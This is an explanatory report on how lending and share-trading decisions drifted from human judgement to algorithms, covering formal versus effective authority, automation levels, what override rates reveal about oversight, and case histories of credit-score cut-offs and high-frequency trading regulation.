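# How Consequential Decisions Moved to Algorithms Without an Explicit Decision to Delegate

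## What it means for a decision to move to an algorithm

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make one at a time. Banks use it to choose borrowers, trading firms to buy and sell shares, sellers to set prices, online platforms to rank what users see, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. In most of these fields, a person or body still holds the right to decide but may no longer shape the outcome, as can happen with a loan application.

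Three banks could have the same written rule, that the loan officer decides, and still handle applications differently. Suppose a customer asks to borrow $10,000. At the first bank, a loan officer reads the file, perhaps meets the customer, and approves or refuses the loan. At the second, the officer does the same but also sees a score, a number that software computes to rank people by a predicted outcome, in this case repayment. At the third, the software compares the score with a cut-off that separates approvals from refusals, and the answer goes out at five o'clock unless the officer objects.

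### Formal and effective authority

That sentence describes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. It leaves open who has effective authority, meaning actual influence over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of a boss and a subordinate to explain how the two come apart. (They called effective authority "real authority".)

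In the model, a subordinate looks into a set of possible projects and recommends one. His boss can overrule him whenever she likes, but to do so sensibly she has to study the projects herself, which takes effort. She learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. When she knows, she picks the project she prefers. When she doesn't, she approves whatever he proposes, because some projects are so bad that picking blindly would be worse. He therefore decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If she has time to study only one proposal in ten and he always knows what the projects are worth, she keeps all of her formal authority but has effective authority over a tenth of the decisions.

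Rubber-stamping is the supervisor's best policy given what she knows, so she need not be lazy to do it. In the model, she does it more when she supervises too many people or has to decide in a hurry. A loan officer with a long queue meets both conditions.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to the same model. An employee works alongside the system and chooses how hard to investigate. The better the system, the less her own investigation adds, so she investigates less, even when she holds the right to decide. The size of this effect can be calculated from the paper's formulas, using its simplest cost of effort and an employee who likes the system's choices as well as her own. If the system finds the best option half the time, she finds it herself in 50% of cases and uses the system's answer in 25%. In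 the rest, neither has an answer and nothing happens. If the system succeeds 80% of the time, she finds the best option herself in only 20% of cases and uses the system's answer in 64%, although nobody has reassigned any authority. These figures follow from assumptions about effort, and how real reviewers behave is an empirical question.

### Advice, default and automatic action

Engineers grade such arrangements by level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the choice of action they used a ten-point scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves,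 and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts without giving the person a chance to object, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

A bare score automates the analysis but not the choice. If the software also prints "refuse" beside the score, it is giving advice, which is level 4. The bank with the five o'clock deadline is at level 6. The default, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes, changes between levels 5 and 6. If the officer is off sick, the customer hears nothing at level 5 but gets the software's answer at level 6. Both levels count as "human in the loop", the usual phrase for an arrangement in which a person must approve, or can stop, each output before it takes effect, so the phrase is a poor guide to who decides. Automatic action starts at level 7, and some lenders already tend toward it. According to *Credit Card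 Lending*, guidance for examiners at the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, credit card banks handle large volumes of accounts with highly automated systems and rely on scoring models.

A low level on the scale does not guarantee that the person has effective authority. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) examines when an algorithm that only gives advice can control the final decision. In one example, a loan manager underrates high probabilities of repayment and treats a true figure of 0.8 as if it were 0.67. If the algorithm reports 0.94 instead, the manager acts as if the figure were 0.8. The manager still signs every loan, but the algorithm controls the decisions. This result depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm must know how the manager reacts, and the manager must have no private information about the customer and must not notice the adjustment. If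 the manager notices and responds strategically, the algorithm can convey only a rough range.

A decision has moved to an algorithm when the outcome of an individual case no longer depends on any person's judgement of that case. People may still set the policy. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) describes each bank as choosing where in its process to use scores and how much weight to give them, and as setting cut-offs to suit the risk it is willing to take. Authority over policy has moved from the branch to people at head office, and that policy may matter more than any single loan. But nobody at head office has read the individual customer's file, and a branch officer's view of it no longer affects the outcome.

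### Explicit delegation and drift

Banks can end up with the five o'clock deadline in different ways. At one bank, the board reads a proposal that officers stop judging loans under $20,000, discusses what officers notice that isn't reflected in the score, and votes in favour. This is explicit delegation, in which someone entitled to decide knowingly hands a class of decisions to a system.

At another bank, a manager buys scores as an aid. A year later, a different manager asks officers to write down a reason when they depart from the score. Head office sets a target for turnaround time, the IT department pre-fills the decision field to save typing, and somebody adds the deadline so that customers don't have to wait over a weekend. Effective authority has moved as far as it did by the board's vote, but by drift, meaning through many smaller choices that nobody presented as a transfer. There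 are competing theories of why drift happens.

Telling drift from explicit delegation in a real history requires asking who decided, what they were told they were deciding, and whether anyone raised the loss of human judgement with them. The board that voted had the authority to decide and was told what it was deciding, including the loss of human judgement. The managers at the drifting bank were also entitled to make their choices, and the reasons they were given (faster service, less typing) were true, but nobody raised the loss with any of them.

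Many real cases will fall in between. A legislature might order the use of a system after hearing only about savings, or a firm might knowingly automate its small cases and then let the limit rise gradually. A board that votes to stop officers reading files has decided to remove their judgment, even if no memo spells that out. Missing records are weak evidence that nobody raised the point, since people discuss such things without taking minutes. But if the people in charge read a warning and went ahead, the claim that nobody decided is false for that case.

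### Why the override rate proves little

An override is a person's departure from what the software recommended or was about to do. If officers override 2% of outputs, it is tempting to conclude that the software runs the bank. That doesn't follow, because a competent officer and a good model will agree about most customers anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. For them, reliance is the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation given that the person's own recommendation was different:

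$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ is the machine's recommendation and *y*ᴴ is the person's own recommendation. The quantity is undefined when the two recommendations are the same. A bank cannot compute it unless it records what its officers would have recommended without the machine.

Low override rates can even be a sign of strong human control. Aghion and Tirole considered counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but noted that a subordinate who expects a refusal never makes the proposal. Similarly, if developers adjust a model until officers stop complaining about it, the officers rarely override it because their judgement has already shaped its output.

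The override rate also doesn't measure whether overrides improve decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who overrides three of its decisions. Every final decision is correct if those three were the system's mistakes, but accuracy drops to 40% if all three were already correct.

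A better measure is the share of the machine's errors that people catch. Say the software handles 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. Officers override 20 outputs, and 5 of those overrides fix an error. They have caught 5 errors out of 50, or 10%, and spoiled 15 outputs that were correct. The same 2% override rate is compatible with very different results:

| Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Share of errors caught | Correct results out of 1,000 |
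|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 950 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 930 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 10% | 940 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40% | 970 |

The officers' 20 overrides caught 5 errors, about five times as many as random overrides would have caught. But they still left the bank with ten more mistakes than it would have had with no overrides. When errors are rare, even a fairly discerning reviewer can spoil more outputs than they correct. It follows from the work of Schoeffer and colleagues that more than 100 overrides in this example would lower accuracy, however skilled the officers. These comparisons count every mistake equally. If a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a spoiled output, the officers' 20 overrides were worthwhile.

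*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly analyzes oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. The officers' hit rate is 10% and their false-alarm rate is 1.6% (15 out of 950). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and adds that a reviewer who spots a problem needs the opportunity and the means to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The officers fail that standard if all mistakes are weighed equally.

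Strictly speaking, all 20 overrides are exercises of effective authority, including the 15 bad ones. The catch rate measures only whether people correct the outputs that are wrong. Its practical drawback is that someone has to find out which outputs those were. A bank learns which of its borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A low catch rate may also just mean that the cases were hard. To account for this, researchers can compare the officers with people who never saw the output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this comparison to estimate acceptance of advice when nobody recorded a first opinion. If officers would have got 30 of those 50 cases right without the software, but got 5 right with it, then the output displaced 25 of those 30 correct judgements. Asking the officers how carefully they check can't replace this comparison. In *Looks Fine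 to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people supervising a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found the measures still fragmented. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, measures the share of wrong AI answers that people adopt, among cases where they began with a different answer, which is roughly the reverse of the catch rate. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices, who may not behave like loan officers.

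### Reversibility

Aghion and Tirole also considered a boss who lets the subordinate act first and can stop him afterwards, but loses something by doing so. She steps in only when she would lose more by letting his choice stand. She lets smaller mistakes stand, although she sees them and has the right to undo them.

Reversibility is the practical ability to return a decision to people, measured in time, money, skill and coordination. A bank that wants its officers to judge loans again has to wait while it recruits and trains them, and then pay them. It has to find people who can assess an application without a score, which may be hard if nobody there has done so for fifteen years. It may also need others to change with it, such as investors who buy its loans and expect a score on each one. Combining these four measures into one figure would mislead, because any one of them can prevent the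 return even when the others are low. For example, a bank with enough money still can't get experienced officers within days. Lock-in occurs when leaving an arrangement is more burdensome than staying, even for those who would prefer another.

### The five cases

This report applies these terms to five cases. In consumer lending, credit scores began as an aid to loan officers and became something lenders had to use. In share trading, orders began to follow one another too quickly for a person to decide on each. In pricing, software began by recommending prices, and sellers came to accept them. On online platforms, ranking software began to choose what people see. In welfare administration, software began to flag claimants as suspected fraudsters.

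People in each of these fields used to settle such matters case by case, which allows a comparison between earlier and current practice. The fields also differ in who held formal authority (lenders and traders in some, public officials in others) and in the time available for a decision, which runs from far less than a second to weeks. If drift occurs in all of them, the habits of one industry cannot fully explain it.

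The five cases were chosen because control moved in every one, which limits them as evidence. They leave out fields where an organisation tried such software and dropped it, or where staff had a score available but kept making the decisions themselves. The cases can show how control moves and whether anyone chose to move it, but not how often it moves when organisations adopt such software, just as a study of bankrupt firms cannot show what share of all firms go bankrupt.

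## Credit scoring: from an aid for lenders to a requirement

For much of the twentieth century, credit managers at banks and department stores decided who could borrow. They met applicants, asked about their money and private lives, and noted how they dressed and behaved, because they believed that repayment depended on character. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how statistical scores replaced this method in most American consumer lending over about fifty years. Mortgage lenders adopted scores late, when the two largest buyers of their loans began to ask for them.

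### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a table of points. To make one, a statistician sorts a lender's old loans into good ones (which borrowers repaid) and bad ones (which they didn't), looks for facts about the applicants that separate the two groups, and gives each fact a weight. Rona-Tas explains in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that the best weights are those whose sum comes closest to the known outcomes. The lender then adds up a new applicant's points and compares the total with a cut-off.

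Suppose a bank finds 40 good loans for every bad one among customers who have held an account for more than five years, and 20 for every bad one among newer customers, so the odds of repayment are twice as high for the first group. If the bank adds 20 points for each doubling of the odds, a long-held account is worth 20 points more than a new one, and an attribute that multiplied the odds by four would be worth 40. In practice the statistician has to estimate all the weights together, because people with long-held accounts may also be more likely to own a home, for example, and giving full points for both would count some of the same information twice.

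Adding points works because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. The total maps to the odds like this:

$$\text{score} = \text{offset} + \frac{\text{points to double the odds}}{\ln 2} \times \ln(\text{odds})$$

The odds are the expected number of good loans per bad one, and the offset moves the whole scale up or down. If 20 points double the odds and a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, the multiplier is about 28.9, the offset is about 502, and a score of 620 means odds of 60 to 1. The FICO score, the best-known American credit score, uses different parameters and runs from 300 to 850.

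| Score | Odds of repayment | Expected defaults per 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 63 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 32 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 16 |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 8 |
| 660 | 240 to 1 | 4 |

On this scale, a borrower at 619 has odds of repaying of about 58 to 1, which means roughly half a default more per 1,000 loans than at 620. Nothing in the formula makes 620 special, so somebody has to choose the cut-off.

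The statistician also has records only for people the lender approved. Rona-Tas points out that a bank couldn't fully solve this by lending to everyone for a while, because different people would apply if they knew nobody was checking.

### A product few lenders wanted

Lenders scored applicants with points before they used statistics. In the 1930s Spiegel, a Chicago mail-order company, and some banks and finance companies gave applicants points for attributes such as occupation, income, neighbourhood and race. The designers chose the attributes partly on their own ideas of what showed moral character.

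David Durand, a doctoral student, used data instead. In a 1941 report for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he applied discriminant analysis, a technique for finding the combination of traits that best separates two groups, to instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income and that women were better risks than men. The report interested other academics, but lenders mostly ignored it.

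Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, met the same indifference. Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, started the firm in 1956, and in 1958 they sent a proposal to the 50 biggest lenders. Only the American Investment Company replied, and it got Fair Isaac's first custom scorecard. Credit managers were reluctant to stop judging character. Most loan records were also on paper, so Fair Isaac's staff had to digitise them before they could analyse them.

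Computerised files removed much of that work. In 1965 Credit Data Corporation, a Californian credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records and sells them to lenders), put all its Los Angeles records on computer. Three years later its president told a House subcommittee that the company could retrieve any of 20 million files in two minutes, and some members thought he was joking. Large retailers such as Macy's, which had already computerised their billing, adopted scoring before most banks.

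Congress then gave lenders a legal reason to want scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its amendments barred them from considering race, sex, marital status and national origin, among other traits. In its rules implementing the amendments, the Federal Reserve separated "statistically sound" ways of judging applicants from all others, but it didn't require lenders to use scorecards. With a scorecard, a lender accused of discrimination could show that it had applied the same points to everyone, which was easier to defend than an officer's impression. Kiviat concludes that this pushed lenders toward scoring. In 1979 Fair told Congress that lenders used scores in 20 to 30% of credit decisions.

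At least one industry representative objected during the hearings that led to the 1974 act, warning that formal criteria would leave so little choice that lending "could almost be viewed as mandated rather than voluntary". The warning was on the public record two decades before mortgage lenders adopted scores. But the representative was defending a company's freedom to choose its customers, not the loan officer's judgement.

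Each of Fair Isaac's early scorecards fitted only one lender's customers, so a bank's scorecard was no use to a department store. In 1989 the company released a general score that any lender could buy, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). The score used only credit bureau records, not income or occupation, so a lender could approve an applicant it had no firsthand knowledge of. Mortgage lenders still needed persuading, and Sally Taylor, then a product manager at the company, recalls explaining the idea to mortgage brokers over lunch.

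### The letters of 1995

American mortgage lenders often sell their loans and lend out the proceeds. Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* reports that about 65% of new mortgage lending in 1993 was bundled into securities and sold to investors. The largest buyers of loans were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the federal government had created to keep money flowing into housing. They issued thick rulebooks on the loans they would accept, but lenders interpreted the rules differently. Poon's 2009 history *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, which draws on interviews with former Fair Isaac staff, adds that brokers could tidy up the credit reports in an application. Freddie Mac wanted a measure of credit history that brokers could not alter.

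On 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* describes the letter as asking them to "supplement" their usual review of credit histories with bureau scores. For scores above 660, a "basic" review was enough. Between 620 and 660, lenders were to do a "comprehensive" one. Below 620, they were to be "cautious", look at every aspect of the credit history, and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances. On its face, this directed more human attention to the difficult cases. The following month, American Banker's *Agencies* reported that Freddie Mac would use scores to identify the loans most likely to default and would review more of them itself.

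Fannie Mae followed in October with an eight-page letter. Its chairman, James Johnson, had just promised a convention of mortgage bankers that the company would not "second-guess loans you have already made" based on the new method. Fannie Mae repeated the promise in the letter but limited it to a transitional period. Lenders would soon have to supply every borrower's name and Social Security number so that Fannie Mae could look up the scores itself. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, written the week after the letter, concluded that lenders had no "genuine alternatives", because Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality control.

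To support the change, Fannie Mae cited evidence that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. American Banker put loans below 620 at about 1% of a typical portfolio. Freddie Mac's evidence implied a smaller share. It found that borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to lose their homes to foreclosure as those above 660, so if they made up 1% of borrowers, they would account for at most about 15% of foreclosures. The figures needn't match, because the companies were counting different events among different loans, and either one was a good reason to look at scores.

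### How advice became a condition of doing business

The two companies could choose which mortgages to buy, but they couldn't tell a bank whom to lend to. For many lenders the difference was small, because a mortgage they couldn't sell might tie up their money for thirty years.

Lenders that sold loans also signed a contract that, according to Bubb and Kaufman, bound them to follow the guidance letters. A lender that didn't could be sued or lose the buyer's business. The contract terms they cite date from 2001 and 2009. A buyer could also make the lender take back a bad loan, which is why Johnson's promise mattered. An officer who approved a borrower with a credit score of 600 was taking a risk on her employer's behalf and needed compensating factors to justify it, whereas at 700 she needed little more than a complete credit history.

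Fannie Mae was under pressure too. Once Freddie Mac was screening by score, lenders could offer the loans it rejected to Fannie Mae, whose rules didn't exclude them. A former Fair Isaac specialist gave Poon this explanation for Fannie Mae's quick adoption of the same thresholds. The October letter is consistent with this account, since it warned lenders that the loans they sold to Fannie Mae should be no riskier than those they sold to Freddie Mac.

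Automated underwriting, in which software assesses the whole application, arrived the same year. Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector to its lenders in February 1995, and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter followed. A lender entered the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's debts relative to income, and other facts. The program quickly returned a recommendation. Applications marked "accept" or "approve" usually needed no further review. Those marked "refer" or "caution" went to a person, who might collect more documents or interview the applicant. There was no "reject" recommendation. The software therefore took over many approvals and left the doubtful cases to people. American Banker reported Freddie Mac's estimate that Loan Prospector would soon handle half of all the loans it bought.

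Private buyers also often required Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which grades securities for investors, tested lenders' software against FICO scores. According to figures Poon quotes from the agency's staff, only 50% of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data in 1998, but virtually all did by 2003. Marketplace describes the change as a decision the two companies made in 1995 to require a FICO score for every mortgage application, but scores took another eight years to become nearly universal.

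By then the score had uses beyond the lending decision. In 2000 Fannie Mae removed FICO scores from the risk calculation in its Desktop Underwriter software and replaced them with details of the borrower's credit history. Lenders still had to submit the scores. Poon infers that investors needed them to compare Fannie Mae's securities with those of other issuers.

People at Freddie Mac with the authority to do so deliberately chose to promote credit scores. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president, told American Banker that the company was the first major player to advocate scores "as an aid to manual underwriting". The lenders did not explicitly delegate their decisions. They held formal authority over each loan, and nobody had asked them to give it up. But other parties' decisions about what to buy gave them one reason after another to let the score settle more cases. Bhide (2017) assigns more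 of the responsibility to government, arguing that American rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores and that this reliance helped the securities market grow.

### How 620 and 660 hardened

Neither number began as a minimum. Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that "we do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score", and Freddie Mac repeatedly said that 620 was not an absolute threshold.

Bubb and Kaufman offer a simple model of why a smooth scale would still produce a sharp boundary. Checking a file by hand costs about the same whoever the applicant is. Call that cost *c*, as a fraction of the loan, and suppose that a check exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. If a share *x* of the people with a given score would repay, checking one of them prevents a bad loan with probability (1 − *x*)*s*. The check is worth its cost only if

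$$x < 1 - \frac{c}{s}$$

If a check costs 1% of the loan and exposes half of future defaulters, the lender should stop checking at the score at which 98% of borrowers would repay. The lender should also refuse borrowers below a lower threshold, where even a clean check isn't reassuring enough. If borrowers will pay back at most $1.10 for each dollar lent, that threshold is an 85% chance of repaying. The model assumes that defaulters repay nothing, which exaggerates the value of checking. Bubb and Kaufman treat 620 as the upper threshold. If they are right, 620 was the score above which an officer's time cost more than it saved, and borrowers just below it could still get loans.

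Programmers then wrote the cut-offs into the software. Both programs estimated risk as a smooth function of the score but applied extra rules to borrowers below 620. An applicant at 620 was noticeably more likely to get an "approve" than a similar applicant at 619, whose file was more likely to go to an underwriter for manual review.

The number of mortgages made between 1997 and 2000 jumps by about 6% at a credit score of 620. The jump grew through the 2000s and was largest in 2009 and 2010. Other economists had attributed it to private investors who preferred loans above that score, but by 2009 the private market had almost disappeared. Even among loans that lenders kept, Bubb and Kaufman found about 40% more just above 620 than just below. Some lenders may have prepared those loans for sale but not sold them, but buyers' refusal to take lower scores can't fully explain the gap. Lenders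 used the same software for the loans they kept as for the loans they sold.

Freddie Mac had intended 660 as a soft minimum for the safest class of loans, which other strengths in an application could offset. Poon shows that underwriters, investors and regulators soon treated it as the line between "prime" and "subprime" borrowers. Formal minimums came later. Fannie Mae introduced them in 2008, with exceptions for some manually underwritten loans, and Freddie Mac's *5202.4* (2016), a section of its guide for lenders, sets a minimum of 620 for borrowers with a usable score. Classic FICO, the version of the score from that era, has also lasted. In July 2026 the companies' regulator was releasing data to help lenders adopt Classic FICO's successors, according to Dodd Frank Update's *FHFA releases historical GSE credit score data* (2026).

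### The case for scoring

Scoring made lending cheaper and faster. In the early 1970s Bank of America needed about a week to decide on a credit card application, with staff reading reports and sometimes telephoning employers. Schnare, speaking for a company that promoted the technology, predicted that savings on mortgages would reach borrowers, and that cutting up-front costs by even $400 would raise the number of African Americans who qualified by 8%. In its *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000), the US consumer protection agency also expected scoring to make decisions faster, cheaper, more objective and more consistent.

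A score also leaves less room for an officer's prejudice. Credit managers had turned people away because of their race or sex, whereas a scorecard gives the same points for the same facts whichever officer uses it. But it can contain its designers' prejudice. Into the early 1970s, some lenders awarded points for race, and in one example a white applicant got 7, a Hispanic applicant 4 and a black applicant none. Because those points were written down, a law could ban them, but proxies were harder to remove. Lenders could still use postal codes, which partly track race. Wide gaps in scores also remained, and a 2007 Federal Reserve study found 52% of black Americans in the lowest fifth of scores, against 30% of Hispanic and 16% of white Americans.

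Cost and consistency are firmer grounds for scoring than accuracy, because the evidence that scores predict better than loan officers is thinner than their success suggests. Rona-Tas cites a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction across many fields. Up to half favoured the mechanical method and at most one in seven favoured people, but only five concerned economic matters, and the model was more than slightly better in only two of those. Most of the research on lending itself came from Fair Isaac. A few independent studies found that officers tended to be wrong when they approved people whom the model had refused. Rona-Tas finds this unconvincing, because the studies compared those borrowers with the average customer rather than with those who had only just passed, and ignored cases in which the officer was stricter than the model.

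### From refusing borrowers to pricing them

Because a score ranks applicants instead of only dividing them at a cut-off, lenders realised that they could charge risky borrowers more rather than refuse them. Poon calls this a move from control by screening to control by risk. Credit card companies made the move first, and specialist mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s, some with hundreds of price levels. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had introduced the score to keep weak loans out of their purchases. By making it a common measure, they also helped private firms to grade, bundle and sell the loans that they did not buy.

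The private market in subprime mortgages collapsed in 2007. Kiviat argues that credit scores contributed to the collapse, first by giving investors an easily understood sign of quality and then by failing to predict how the loans would perform. A scorecard bases its predictions on past patterns, so they go wrong when those patterns change. House prices had been rising and then fell. Lending practices also changed, and if a lender stops verifying incomes, a score of 640 no longer indicates the same risk as it did for older loans.

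Researchers disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on this. Bubb and Kaufman attribute the higher default rate just above 620 to the lighter review that the guidelines allowed. A popular argument treats that default rate as proof that selling loans made lenders careless, but in their data the share of loans sold doesn't jump at that score. They take their findings as evidence that large buyers could partly control lenders' behaviour. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, also trace effects to the underwriting rules. They compared early systems with different characteristics by studying places exposed to the first lenders to adopt each one, and found that Loan Prospector raised the share of lending at high loan-to-income ratios by around 30%. House prices rose early in those places. They attribute these effects to the new statistical rules,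 separately from automation itself, so the people who set the rules at Freddie Mac influenced borrowing and house prices as well as the speed of approvals.

### Where loan officers still decide

Lenders call it a "low-side override" when they lend to someone whose score is below the cut-off, and a "high-side override" when they refuse someone whose score is above it. Freddie Mac's guide, in *5203.2* (2018), requires lenders to determine whether a borrower's credit reputation is acceptable even if the score is above the minimum.

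Some loan officers use this discretion. Kiviat describes research at banks, credit unions and community lenders in which staff tried to learn the story behind a middling or low score. They noticed whether applicants were polite and turned up on time, and a poor score worried them less when they thought well of the person. Credit managers worked in much the same way before scoring, with the same room for insight and favouritism. The practice also varies by lender and by loan. Some lenders barely use scores, while others rely on them so heavily that it is unclear whether the score is itself the decision, a question the EU's top court addressed in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau.

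Judging when to depart from a score is harder for someone who doesn't know how it works. At a 1999 FTC public forum, a man preparing to buy a house said he could find out which facts affected his score but not how they affected it. The mortgage professionals he consulted couldn't tell him, and seemed to know less about scoring than he did.

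## High-frequency trading: how trades became too fast for people to decide

Share traders used to have time to look at a price before accepting it. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in financial markets, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Programs now compete to respond to price changes within millionths of a second. Much of this change went through formal decisions, including a vote by the US regulator after it received more than 2,000 comment letters.

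### How people ran the market

An order book lists the unfilled orders to buy or sell a share. If the highest price anyone will pay (the bid) is $20.00 and the lowest price anyone will sell at (the offer) is $20.05, the five-cent gap is the spread. Someone who wants to trade at once has to accept one of those prices, so buying a share and immediately selling it costs five cents. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

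A market maker posts both a bid and an offer, hoping to buy from one customer, sell to another and keep the spread. The danger is that news arrives and somebody trades at the old price before the market maker can change it.

On the New York Stock Exchange, specialists did this job. Each stock had one specialist, who stood at a fixed post on the trading floor, kept the order book, ran a spoken auction among brokers, and traded with the firm's own money when buyers or sellers were scarce. Specialists also published the best bid and offer by hand. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, describe how a pension fund might have bought 30,000 IBM shares. It could hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time over the day, and the broker would use judgement to avoid driving up the price.

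### How a fast program earns money

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed high-frequency traders over several years. In *Be grateful for drizzle* (2014), they describe two ways for a program to make money. One is market-making, in which the program posts bids and offers and keeps updating them. The other is to accept a bid or offer already in the order book just before the price moves.

Both depend on the same signals. A program can check whether buy or sell orders are piling up in the order book, and it can watch the same share on other exchanges. It can also watch the E-Mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. News about the overall value of American shares usually affects the E-Mini first and the shares a fraction of a second later.

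Say a market maker is offering shares at $20.01 when the E-Mini jumps, and the shares are now worth $20.04. Anyone who accepts this stale offer gains three cents a share at the market maker's expense. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, rival programs send orders to buy, and the exchange's computer processes whichever message arrives first. A person trying to cancel the offer by hand would almost always be too late.

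Aquilina and colleagues use a model that shows what this does to slow traders. Suppose *N* equally fast firms take part in each race and a stale quote is worth *L* to whoever hits it. Between races, the quote earns *R* from ordinary customers. A fast firm that posts the quote loses *L* unless its cancellation arrives first, which happens one time in *N*. A fast firm that tries to hit somebody else's quote wins *L* one time in *N*. Competition narrows the spread until both activities pay the same:

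$$R - \frac{N-1}{N}L = \frac{L}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = L$$

A slow trader who posts the same quote also earns *R* but loses *L* in every race, and so only breaks even. With five fast firms and £2 at stake, each fast firm makes an average of 40p per race, and ordinary customers cover the £2 through the spread. After rent and wages the slow trader loses money, so human market makers would give up even without a rule excluding them.

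### Faster venues and smaller price steps

Island, an electronic trading venue launched in 1996, let such programs trade without a human dealer. Its computers matched orders automatically within thousandths of a second and displayed the order book. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, allowed venues like Island because it wanted more competition. Island later merged into Inet, and Nasdaq, the New York exchange's main rival, adopted Inet's technology as its own trading system. Traders on Inet cancelled many of their orders within two seconds.

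The SEC also ordered exchanges to quote prices in pennies, and they completed the change in 2001. Until then, the smallest price step was commonly a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. A market maker who bought and sold 1,000 shares at the narrowest possible spread earned $62.50 before the change and $10 after it. The work took a person just as long as before, but a program could do it thousands of times a day at almost no extra cost.

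Prices could also now change in much smaller steps. Hendershott and colleagues counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and reports of trades) for large companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The average company's stock had about 35 messages a minute at the start of 2001 and about 250 by the end of 2005. Over the same period, the value of shares traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100.

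In 2003 the exchange stopped relying on specialists to publish the best bid and offer. Instead, software called autoquote published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Specialists still ran the auctions, but programs elsewhere no longer had to wait for a person to publish a new price, so they sent more orders.

### Why a person's quote lost its standing

By then, the same stock traded in many places at once, and customers often got a worse price than another venue was displaying. The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005), which set out new rules for the national market, estimated that this happened in one of every 40 trades and, in many active Nasdaq stocks, affected one of every 11 shares traded.

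Exchanges already had an agreement to avoid such trades, but it was decades old and written for trading floors. It treated a specialist's quote and a computer's quote alike. If the floor had the best price, a broker's system had to send the order there and wait for a person to respond. During the wait, the next-best price at an electronic venue might disappear too. The SEC compared a typical automated response of one second with a manual response of 15 seconds.

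Rule 611, the most disputed part of the new regulation, required every trading venue to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades at prices worse than a "protected" quote elsewhere. A quote was protected only if an incoming order could execute against it immediately and automatically. Suppose a specialist offered shares at $20.00 but had to confirm each sale by hand, while an electronic venue offered them at $20.01. The electronic venue could now sell at $20.01 because the specialist's better offer was not protected.

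The SEC put manual quotes at a disadvantage in two other ways. It told exchanges to stop their members from habitually posting bids that equalled or exceeded another venue's protected offer, since this confuses the market, but it let automated quotes do this to manual ones. It also stopped manual quotes from earning exchanges a share of the revenue from selling market data, which came to $393.7 million in 2004 after the cost of running the shared data systems.

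Exchanges could still let people quote prices by hand, but they then had to persuade brokers to wait for prices that everyone else could legally ignore.

The SEC expected this to bring "a significant expansion of automated trading" in exchange-listed shares and thought that all investors would benefit. It said that professional traders whose strategies depended on milliseconds usually helped other investors by being ready to trade, but that if their interests conflicted with those of long-term investors, long-term investors came first. It added that it made little sense to call someone who held a share for a few seconds an investor.

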